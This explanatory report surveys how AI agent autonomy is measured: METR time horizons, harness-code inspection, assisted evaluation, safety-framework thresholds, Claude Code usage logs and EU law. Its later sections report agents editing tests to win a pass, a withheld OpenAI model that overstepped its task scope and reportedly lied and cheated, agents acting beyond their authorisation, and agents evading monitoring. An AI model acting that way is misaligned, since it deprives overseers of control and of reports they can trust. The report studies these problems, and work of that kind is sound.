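A developer can describe an agent's overseer, fallback and permissions before anyone uses it, but someone has to test the agent to confirm the description. The best-known method is to measure how long a task the model can complete alone, but this doesn't measure autonomy. Testers can also read the program's code for settings that let it act without a person, or give the model more and more help until it succeeds.

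### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, measures models by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

To measure how long each task takes a person, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They have about five years' experience on average, and METR asks them to do each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 ×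 4), whereas the ordinary average is two and a half.

The model attempts each task six times without human help, and a program scores the results. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give a formula for the curve that is equivalent to this one:

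log-odds of success = slope × log₂(time horizon ÷ task length)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When a task is as long as the 50% horizon, success and failure are equally likely, so the log-odds are zero. The slope is how much the log-odds fall each time the task's length doubles.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 240 minutes and a slope of 0.6. A 60-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the log-odds of success are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.2), or about 77%.

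| Time the task takes a person | Log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2.4 | 92% |
| 60 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 240 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 480 minutes | −0.6 | 35% |
| 960 minutes | −1.2 | 23% |

The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. This model's 80% horizon is about 48 minutes, and its 99% horizon would be about 71 seconds if the curve held for such short tasks. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not 99% ones, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. An owner who wants an overnight agent to be right 99 times in 100 therefore can't learn much from a four-hour 50% horizon.

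If the slope were 1.0 instead of 0.6, the 50% horizon would still be 240 minutes, but the 80% horizon would rise to about 92 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in how reliably they do shorter jobs.

A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, and a model can reliably succeed at some while reliably failing at others. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

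### The latest values and how far to trust them

In early 2026, the newest models' time horizons began to exceed what METR's tasks could measure reliably. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) announced an enlarged set of tasks in January, it had already acknowledged that the newest models failed relatively few of them. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

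On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. According to Cotra, it doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025.

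The update also included work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a working week therefore applies to tasks with a checkable answer, and a model may do much worse at a week of deciding what to work on.

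Even for checkable tasks, a single horizon depends heavily on the method. In a March note on the roughly 230 tasks it used before the update, METR (2026) estimated that the choice of tasks often makes the horizon uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. No task in that set was longer than 30 hours. For recent models, fitting other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

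The human times are uncertain as well. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR had no valid human timing for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. For the other tasks, METR counts only successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend seems much more reliable than the horizon for any one model.

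Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks taking 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of human time. Equal ratios of time therefore don't represent equal gains in ability. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

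Time horizons also appear shorter in ordinary work than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimated METR horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the estimates from a general index of AI capabilities, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. But a gap in this direction isn't surprising, since METR describes its tasks as "cleaner" than real work, with clear instructions and success that a program can check.

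### Why a time horizon is not an autonomy level

METR says a time horizon describes how difficult a task is, measured by how long it takes a person, not how long an agent can act autonomously. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a task that takes a person four hours in under an hour.

A long run doesn't prove a long time horizon either. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Even if its model had a time horizon of only a few minutes, the overnight agent could spend eight hours checking invoices one after another.

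METR's test also can't measure differences in how much people take part, because every model works without help. If a programmer turns on approvals for the coding agent, the model's horizon stays at 240 minutes, but the agent now needs a person to approve every action.

It is easy to confuse what a model can do with what it is allowed to do without permission. Cihon and colleagues compare several autonomy scales in a table, and one column lists task lengths from a 2024 METR guide. Tasks of a few minutes are near the bottom, and tasks of a week or a month are at level 5, beside full driving automation. By that measure, a model that can do a week's work would be at or near the top of the scale even inside a product that asks permission before every command.

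A time horizon still helps someone decide how much autonomy to assign. If the overnight agent's job would take a person two days and its model has a four-hour horizon, the owner should probably split up the job or check it partway through.

### Reading the code

Cihon and colleagues inspect the code of an agent's harness instead of running the agent. This costs less than a live test, and the agent can't damage anything while they assess it. They score five attributes, each on a three-step scale. The table below gives the two ends of each scale for applications built with AutoGen.

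| Attribute | Least autonomous | Most autonomous | What the raters look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (impact) | Conversation only | Can run any code | Whether the developer turned code execution off |
| Environment (impact) | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the machine itself | Whether code runs in a Docker container, a sealed-off part of the machine |
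| Orchestration (oversight) | Agents interact in a fixed order | Agents can interact without limit | A maximum number of rounds or automatic replies |
| Human in the loop (oversight) | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | The human-input setting |
| Observability (oversight) | Users get a dashboard or explanations | No logs | Code that records or displays what the agents do |

Three researchers scored ten applications, five popular on the code-sharing site GitHub and five they considered significant for other reasons. They gave eight applications the highest score for actions, seven for environment, seven for human involvement and three for orchestration. None got the highest score for observability, because every application kept some sort of log or displayed its activity.

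Two of the applications, Langflow and GPT-Academic, show why the separate scores matter. Both got the highest scores for actions, environment and orchestration, but Langflow never consults its user and GPT-Academic always does. The scores for actions and environment describe permissions rather than autonomy.

Cihon and colleagues measured the raters' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Overall, it was 0.64, which they call substantial. Agreement was 0.67 for orchestration and 0.65 for human involvement, but only 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions. The low figure for actions may be partly due to the statistic, because kappa tends to fall when nearly all cases are in one category. The raters also had difficulty because developers can write their own tools or add a second framework, and AutoGen's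 settings don't show what those can do.

Some settings provide less oversight than they appear to. An AutoGen agent set to "always" ask for human input may continue after a delay if its developer has also given it an automatic reply. An agent running overnight with both settings could ask its owner a question, get no answer and carry on. An inspector who checked only the human-input setting would still give this agent the lowest autonomy score.

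Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that inspecting an agent's code can miss behaviour that appears only in complex surroundings, changes the agent makes in response to its user, and the effects of its own earlier actions. Inspection also can't establish whether the user is competent to answer the agent's questions. Their scoring leaves out goals, interactions between agents and fallbacks, so an inspection of the overnight agent wouldn't cover what happens when it fails.

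Inspection works best for assigned autonomy that a developer has fixed in advance. An inspector of the coding agent would learn that approvals can be turned on or off and which setting is the default, but not which setting a particular programmer uses. The default is worth knowing because most developers in the sample kept AutoGen's defaults. Composio, however, consistently let code run outside the protected container.

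### Adding help until the agent succeeds

Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't capture how agents and users interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI stands by to help the agent. The purpose is to find the least help that the agent needs to pass, and then to match that help to one of their five user roles. They outline the procedure as follows:

1. The tester chooses a pass rate, called T, and runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches T, the tester classes it as L5.
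2. If the agent falls short, the tester repeats the tasks with the help an L4 user would give, such as approving or rejecting actions.
3. If it still falls short, the tester adds L3 help, such as expertise and preferences, and continues down the levels until the agent reaches T.
4. The helper keeps a record of what they did, and the tester uses it to decide the level.

Suppose T is 80% and the agent passes 55% of the tasks alone. With approvals it passes 70%, perhaps because the helper rejects some bad actions before they do damage. When the agent can also consult the helper, it passes 85%, so the tester stops there and classes the agent as L3.

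That result depends on the choice of T. With a threshold of 70%, the same agent would be at L4, and with 50% it would be at L5. At 90%, the tester would have to continue to L2. The result also depends on chance. With 100 tasks, a pass rate of 85% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 77% to 91%, so the agent's true pass rate might not exceed 80% even with consultation.

The helper's skill also affects the measurement. An experienced engineer might solve half the problem while answering a question, but a new customer might have nothing useful to add. Testers could reduce this difficulty by using the kind of helper the agent will have after release and recording how much time the helper spends. For the service voice agent, testers would also have to decide whether the helper plays the customer or a supervisor.

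METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows how to measure human time. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The pilot didn't classify anyone's role, but it would be useful for assisted evaluations to record minutes of human work too, because two agents could both need consultation at L3 while one takes five minutes of a person's time and the other takes three hours.

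The full procedure is expensive because reaching L1 takes five rounds. Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the tester expects and adjusting the help from there.

### When a better model changes the level

Suppose the developer now replaces the agent's model with a better one. The new version passes 82% of the tasks alone, so the assisted evaluation classes it as L5 after the first round, even though its tools, instructions and approval settings haven't changed.

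This result conflicts with Feng and colleagues' own definition, in which autonomy depends on how an agent is "designed to operate". Their test instead measures the least help an agent needs to pass, and more capable agents need less help. Easier tasks would also reduce the help needed and so raise the measured autonomy level.

They could reply that the model is part of the agent's design, and they do want a certified agent reassessed after its technical specifications change. This is a good reason to repeat the test, but it doesn't explain why the level should rise when the developer still intends the user to be a consultant.

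A better defence is that a more capable agent may get stuck less often and ask for less help. Feng and colleagues describe the aim as measuring the involvement that an agent requests, and a real fall in requests would mean that it exercises more autonomy. But the first round has no helper, so an agent that would have asked a helper 20 questions might guess the answers, pass and count as L5.

Approval settings create the opposite problem. A very capable coding agent that can't act without approval would stop at its first command and fail the first round. If the tester turned approvals off, the agent might pass easily, but the tester would then be assessing a different deployment.

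Assisted evaluation is therefore more useful for checking an assigned level than for discovering one. The agent in the first example needs consultation to reach 80%, so a developer who plans to release it at L5 should reconsider. After the change of model, the developer could allow more independence but could also reasonably keep the consultations, for example because customers like to choose between options. A tester should report the help an agent needs separately from the help its design provides.

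### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

The largest AI developers also use autonomy-related tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Their safety frameworks are company policies that list dangerous capabilities and what the company must do if a model has them. For example, the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a checkpoint similar to a time horizon, which a model reached if it could do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours.

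Feng and colleagues criticise the 2024 frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind for basing thresholds on whether a model can complete certain tasks autonomously, because this leaves out models that need only a simple approval. They would rather measure how much help the model needs, which an assisted evaluation does well.

Anthropic's current threshold for AI research is based on the speed of AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate reached before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI doing the research rather than from more computing power or other resources.

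This threshold doesn't require any agent to work alone. Progress could double because thousands of agents run experiments unattended, or because researchers get much more done with assistants whose every action they approve. The danger Anthropic is trying to anticipate may be similar in both cases, but the agents' autonomy is very different.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind took a similar approach in their 2025 frameworks. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reached the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. The "Critical" threshold covered fully automated AI research. OpenAI had previously tracked "model autonomy" as a separate category, but the 2025 version moved "long-range autonomy" to a list of subjects for further research. Google DeepMind's framework had one threshold for AI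 that substantially accelerates AI development and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI.

Only the thresholds for full automation imply that people are no longer involved in the work, and even those describe what a model can do. Focusing on capability makes sense for a safety framework, because someone might steal the model or remove its restrictions. But a regulator can't use these thresholds to infer how independently a released product acts.

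Outsiders may also find it hard to check whether a company has crossed a threshold. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) evaluated it using access to the model and information from the company. METR concluded that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but probably couldn't fully automate AI research and development. METR did the work under an unpaid agreement and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit.

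METR had much more access to internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Newsroom America reports its finding that AI progress at the company may have doubled in speed. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. In a securities filing, the company had said only that it might do so imminently. It amended the filing on 10 November to say that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

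### What an evaluation must report

Suppose two companies each report that their overnight agent completed 85% of its test tasks. One agent could only read files, ran for up to 30 minutes and had an engineer to answer its questions. The other could send emails, ran for eight hours and had no help. A buyer could infer almost nothing from these scores about which agent could safely work alone.

Lassiter and Bent describe the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, one attempt to make results easier to compare. It runs agents through a common test program and tracks costs, which vary with the harness and the amount of text the model processes. It also analyses logs for signs that an agent took a shortcut to a high score.

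A useful report needs at least the five items below. The last column gives invented entries for one test of the overnight agent.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The model, the harness and every tool it could call | One named model that can search files, run code and draft emails |
| Permissions | The data and accounts it could use, and which limits the software enforced | Reads two accounts; edits a copy of one database; can't send the emails |
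| Help allowed | Who could help, what they could do and how much they did | An engineer could answer questions and answered 14, which took 35 minutes in total |
| Run length | How long it ran, separately from how long the work would take a person | Up to eight hours; the tasks take a person one to six hours |
| Stopping rules | What ended a run, and how the tester counted it | Stopped when finished, after two failed attempts at a step, or at eight hours; unfinished runs counted as failures |

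The model and the harness both belong under tools, because changing either can change the score. Before running the main test, METR tries a new model on a small set of development tasks, chooses a suitable harness and fixes spurious failures. Another tester using the same model with a poor harness might get a much lower score.

Stopping rules need particular care because an agent that runs out of text allowance can look the same as one that can't do the task. METR limits the time and text an agent can use, then checks whether it had enough text. A report should also distinguish between an agent that stopped because it recognised a problem and one that the tester had to shut down. Both runs may count as failures, but an owner who plans to leave an agent unsupervised would much prefer the first.

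Testers must also report how they checked for cheating. An agent that edits the test to get a pass has completed the run without help, and an automatic score alone would record it as a success. METR uses models, keyword searches and people to find runs in which an agent may have exploited the scoring program, and several people then review those runs.

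## Measuring autonomy in use

Tests before release show how an agent behaves in conditions a tester has chosen. Once people are using the agent, its developer can measure its exercised autonomy indirectly by recording how long it works between messages, how often users approve or interrupt its actions, and which tools it calls. Much of the public evidence comes from the study Anthropic published in February 2026, or from researchers who later repeated parts of it.

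### Two kinds of log

Anthropic used data from Claude Code and from its public API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. Because Anthropic makes Claude Code, it could follow entire sessions, including the approvals and interruptions. But those sessions show how people use a single product, mostly for programming.

The API covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which API requests belong to the same session, so it analysed tool calls one at a time. If a company's agent looks up an order, issues a refund and emails the customer, the API data contain three actions but no record of the run as a whole. Anthropic also can't see whether the company's staff check the results afterwards.

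### How long an agent works alone

The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

The rise was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic infers that it came not only from better models but also from users gaining trust and attempting bigger tasks, and from improvements to the product. This is plausible, although the rise could also look smooth if users switched to new models gradually. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses Claude Code data from companies that track their programmers' output, did find a jump. The 99.9th percentile for Claude Opus 4.7 went above 150 minutes soon after the model's release,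 then settled near 90, within the earlier model's usual range.

Turn length is a weak measure of autonomy because it can change while the user's involvement stays the same. A faster model shortens turns. Anthropic sells a fast mode that produces text 2.5 times as quickly, which would cut a 40-minute turn spent entirely on producing text to 16 minutes. Splitting the work between several agents at once also shortens turns, while waiting lengthens them. Jellyfish Research found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for other software to finish. The log also doesn't record whether the user was watching during a turn.

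Anthropic warns against comparing turn lengths directly with METR's time horizons, which are measured in human working time. METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, while the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. An agent that took 42 minutes to do a job that takes a person five hours would fit both figures.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study of open-source programmers, notes that its 99.9th percentile turn of 55 minutes is well below a METR horizon of 12 hours. Anthropic suggests that the two kinds of measurement together show people giving models less freedom than the models can handle. That may be true, but the gap can't establish it, because the two measurements are of different quantities.

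Anthropic's data on its own staff are better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. So people intervened less without getting worse results, at least by Claude's classification of which sessions succeeded. However, Anthropic's staff probably know the tool unusually well.

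### Approvals and interruptions

New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%.

These results seem to conflict, but Anthropic has a sensible explanation. Users who approve every action can stop a bad one before it starts, so they seldom need to interrupt, whereas users who turn approvals off have to step in while the agent is working. On this account, experienced users move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed.

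However, the figures don't prove that experienced users are watching. Nobody interrupted the other 91% of turns, and the log can't show how many of those turns a user watched. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. And people who disliked the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session, in which case the two groups differ in more than experience.

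Users sometimes interrupt Claude for reasons other than correcting it. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrected something, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone. A rising interruption rate could therefore partly reflect impatience.

Agents also stop by themselves. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, most commonly to offer a choice between approaches. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse in their Claude Code sessions, where users interrupted in 4.5% of turns and the agent asked for clarification in about 3%, a rate they found surprisingly low. The difference might come from the users, the dates or how each team counted questions.

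Baumann and colleagues also counted "pushback", where the user's next message corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports a failure. Pushback followed about 46% of prompts, so counting only interruptions misses most of what users do to control an agent. But pushback comes after the agent's turn has ended, so it can't prevent actions the agent took during that turn.

Approval rates also depend on the product's default. Anthropic collected its figures before it made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users, and in October 2026 it announced the same change for most Claude apps. A rise since then in the share of sessions without manual approval wouldn't show that users trust the agent more.

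Even an accurate approval rate is a poor measure of how carefully people review what they approve. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running commands or reading sensitive files, without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference wasn't significant. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without looking closely. The answers were self-reported, and the developers may well have overstated how careful they were.

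### What single tool calls show

Anthropic had Claude score the same 998,481 API tool calls for risk as well as autonomy. A risk score of 1 means a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 means it could cause substantial harm.

The average autonomy and risk scores for a group of similar calls often differ. Routine checks on computer systems, which scored high for autonomy, averaged only 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few groups scored high on both. Some of the riskiest groups seem to have been security tests, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the financial trades in its data really took place. It also left out groups with too few calls or customers, so a dangerous but rare use might not appear.

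Three other figures come from the same calls:

- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.
- 73% appeared to involve a person in some way.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

The second figure, 73%, is an upper bound on the human involvement visible in the data. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, it might count a person as involved because they wrote a message that the agent was later moderating, even though they had no control over the agent. Being involved "in some way" is also much weaker than approving an action. The true total could still be higher than 73%, because a customer's staff may review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

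A person appeared to take part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds.

About 8,000 calls in the sample are irreversible, though they make up a small share of the total. That share also depends on how many harmless calls surround each serious one. If the overnight agent reads 199 invoices and then makes one payment, only 0.5% of its calls are irreversible, even though it sends money every night.

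Counting calls also gives a distorted picture of who uses agents. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, which led The Decoder to run the headline "AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else". But Anthropic points out that programming takes many calls in a row. If a coding job took 100 calls and a customer-service job took four, coding would account for 96% of the calls even if there were equal numbers of both jobs.

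### The parts played by model, user and product

Anthropic's main conclusion is that an agent's autonomy in use depends on the model, the user and the product together. The model can stop and ask, the user can switch off approvals or interrupt, and the product sets the default and determines how easy it is to see what the agent is doing. Tests of the model before release therefore cannot fully predict how independently it will act.

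There is good evidence that an agent's autonomy depends partly on its user. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in their answers, while differences between activities explained only 2%. Neither explained the remaining 70%, which would include changes in individual developers' habits from one activity to another.

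Wu and colleagues first based their survey question on Feng and colleagues' five user roles, but people in the pilot found the roles slow and hard to interpret. The researchers replaced them with a plain five-point scale from close supervision to independent work.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and measured who made the decisions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. This measure separates planning from execution, which turn length does not, since a programmer can plan a job in detail and still leave the agent to carry it out alone. The agent took about five actions in response to a typical prompt from a novice at the task and about 12 in response to one from an expert.

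These results support the claim that models, users and defaults jointly produce autonomy, but they don't show how much each contributes. Usage logs alone can't separate the causes, because all three change over the same months. A company could measure the effect of defaults by randomly assigning different ones to similar users of the same model and comparing what happens.

Both of Anthropic's Claude Code studies also cover only interactive sessions. The second describes the non-interactive use it excludes as a substantial share of activity. That use would include much of what the overnight agent does, so these figures provide the least information about the most independent of the four test systems.

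### Evidence from outside Anthropic

The two outside studies that measured turn length give results broadly similar to Anthropic's, but their turn-length figures also come from Claude Code.

| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues | Jellyfish Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose use | Interactive users in general | Open-source programmers who chose to share their logs | Programmers at companies |
| Median | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds | 1 minute |
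| 99.9th percentile | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes | 94 minutes |
| Turns interrupted | 5% to 9%, rising with experience | 4.5% | Not separated from other messages |

Jellyfish's formula adds a minute to every turn, so its median can't fall under a minute and is less informative than it looks. Jellyfish also switches between "session" and "turn" when describing these lengths.

Jellyfish measured supervision as the share of time a person was active. By that measure, 83% of the longest turns had low supervision, compared with 9% of ordinary ones. Part of this difference arises because the share falls as the agent works longer, even if the user does the same amount. If a user spends two minutes typing an instruction and the agent works for one minute, the user is active 67% of the time. If the agent works for 94 minutes, the same two minutes make up 2% of the time.

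OpenAI has estimated the share of tasks that agents used by its own researchers finish without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. These estimates reflect success as well as independence, so a better model would raise them even if researchers supervised it exactly as before.

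Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research teams were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explains that researchers often run several sessions at once. The ratio measures the amount of agent work, not its autonomy, because a person who checked on three agents all day would produce about the same ratio as one who left them alone.

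Other sources look beyond coding products but measure use less directly. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracks 177,436 public tools built on MCP, a common standard for connecting models to other software. A published tool shows what an agent could do, but not whether anyone approves the action. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports an August survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In that survey, 56% let some changes to live systems go ahead on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. Such a large fall in one month may partly reflect differences in who answered. The question also concerned assigned autonomy rather than autonomy in use.

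### What to count in a conversation

Most of these measures barely apply to the advice chatbot. It never asks for approval, and its turns last seconds no matter how much a user depends on it. The service voice agent has two closer equivalents, call length and escalation rate (the share of calls it passes to staff), but the coding studies don't report either of them.

Suppose a company's voice agent transfers 50 of 1,000 calls to a person. The other 950 callers might include people who got their refund, people who gave up, and people who believed a wrong answer. If the transfer rate falls from 5% to 2%, the agent may be solving more problems or failing to notice when it needs help. The company would have to check what happened to the callers afterwards to know which.

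Some data on conversations exist. The Boston trial of Google's diagnostic chatbot provides an intervention rate, but the trial had far more oversight than a commercial service would have. Anthropic's API sample included agents that sort customer-service requests, with autonomy scores above 6, but the sample consists of separate tool calls, so it doesn't reveal how long a conversation lasted or whether a person took over.

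*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses 695 incidents, some of which involve chat assistants. In one, Snapchat's My AI told a user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's. Collections like this can help identify what goes wrong, but they can't show how often, because nobody has counted the comparable conversations without incidents.

Baumann and colleagues' pushback measure would be easier to apply to chat, since a researcher could count the messages in which users correct or reject a reply. But it would miss the users who matter most here, those who act on a reply without checking it. Jake Moffatt, for example, didn't push back against Air Canada's chatbot, because the answer seemed right. To learn how often this happens, researchers would have to follow users beyond the chat log or at least ask them.

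### When an agent goes beyond its assignment

Careless approvals aren't the only way an agent can exceed its assigned autonomy. It can also do things that nobody asked it to do.

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). One reason was that the model didn't stay within the scope of its tasks (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI expected the model to be much better at working without human help (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

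The usual measures show whether an agent works without help, but not whether it stays within its limits. An agent that exceeds its permissions to finish a job may produce a long, uninterrupted turn and a completed task. On every measure in the table above, it would look like a well-behaved agent that its user trusted. OpenAI found this problem in internal testing, so the case shows that exercised autonomy can exceed assigned autonomy, but not how often this happens with released products.

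Reports from users suggest that released models also overstep their instructions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts accounts of failed delegation and finds that 7.5% describe an agent acting outside the intended scope of its task. One user wanted only recommendations, but the agent began rewriting the document. In 4.2% of the accounts, the agent took a serious or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and in 1.2% it asked unnecessarily. These are shares of complaints, and people may be more likely to complain about a deleted file than about an unnecessary question.

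In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of developers said one reason they intervene is that an agent has changed more than they requested. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis of logs by the research organisation Transluce, which found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions.

Such cases don't require an attacker or a malicious user. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) builds a test from 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded what a well-meaning person had authorised, and most of the pressures it tests arise in everyday work. It treats going outside the assigned scope as a harm to the relationship between the person and the agent, even if nothing else goes wrong. That fits the distinction between assigned and exercised autonomy, because an agent can exceed its assigned autonomy even when the result is good.

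Measuring the excess requires a record of what the person assigned, and often there isn't one. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 11,579 coding sessions, which found that developers rarely specify a task fully at the start and instead refine it as they go. If the overnight agent's owner has written that it may read two named accounts, a log entry showing that it read a third is enough to establish that it exceeded its assignment. But reviewers reading the same log could reasonably disagree about whether the agent should have paid the invoices if the owner only told it to "sort out the invoices".

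## Degrees of autonomy in current law and official guidance

A regulator who wants stricter rules for more independent systems has to specify which systems those are. The EU's AI Act refers to "varying levels" of autonomy in its definition of AI, and to a "level of autonomy" in its rules on human oversight and its criteria for the most powerful models, but it doesn't define any of these levels. Some official guidance does define levels, while US state laws on chatbots mostly rely on other features.

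### Autonomy in the EU definition of AI

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, and that is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, interprets autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to operate without human intervention.

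The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) require little independence. A system has enough if it can generate an output that no person has "explicitly and exactly specified", even if a person has to supply every input. Only a system designed to work entirely under manual control has too little. The advice chatbot meets the requirement because it writes the answer to its user's question. The coding agent meets it whether or not a person has to approve its actions.

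Most autonomy scales put the advice chatbot at or near the bottom because its user makes every decision. The guidelines also describe autonomy in terms of human involvement, but in their examples it depends on whether a person or the system produces the output. A chatbot can therefore be autonomous enough to count as AI under EU law and still have almost no autonomy on those scales.

The guidelines call inference "key" to bringing about autonomy. If that is right, the autonomy condition probably excludes very little, because nearly any system that can infer how to generate an output will also meet it. The guidelines do exclude some software for speeding up mathematical optimisation, but they do so because of its limited ability to analyse patterns and adjust its output, not because of how closely people supervise it.

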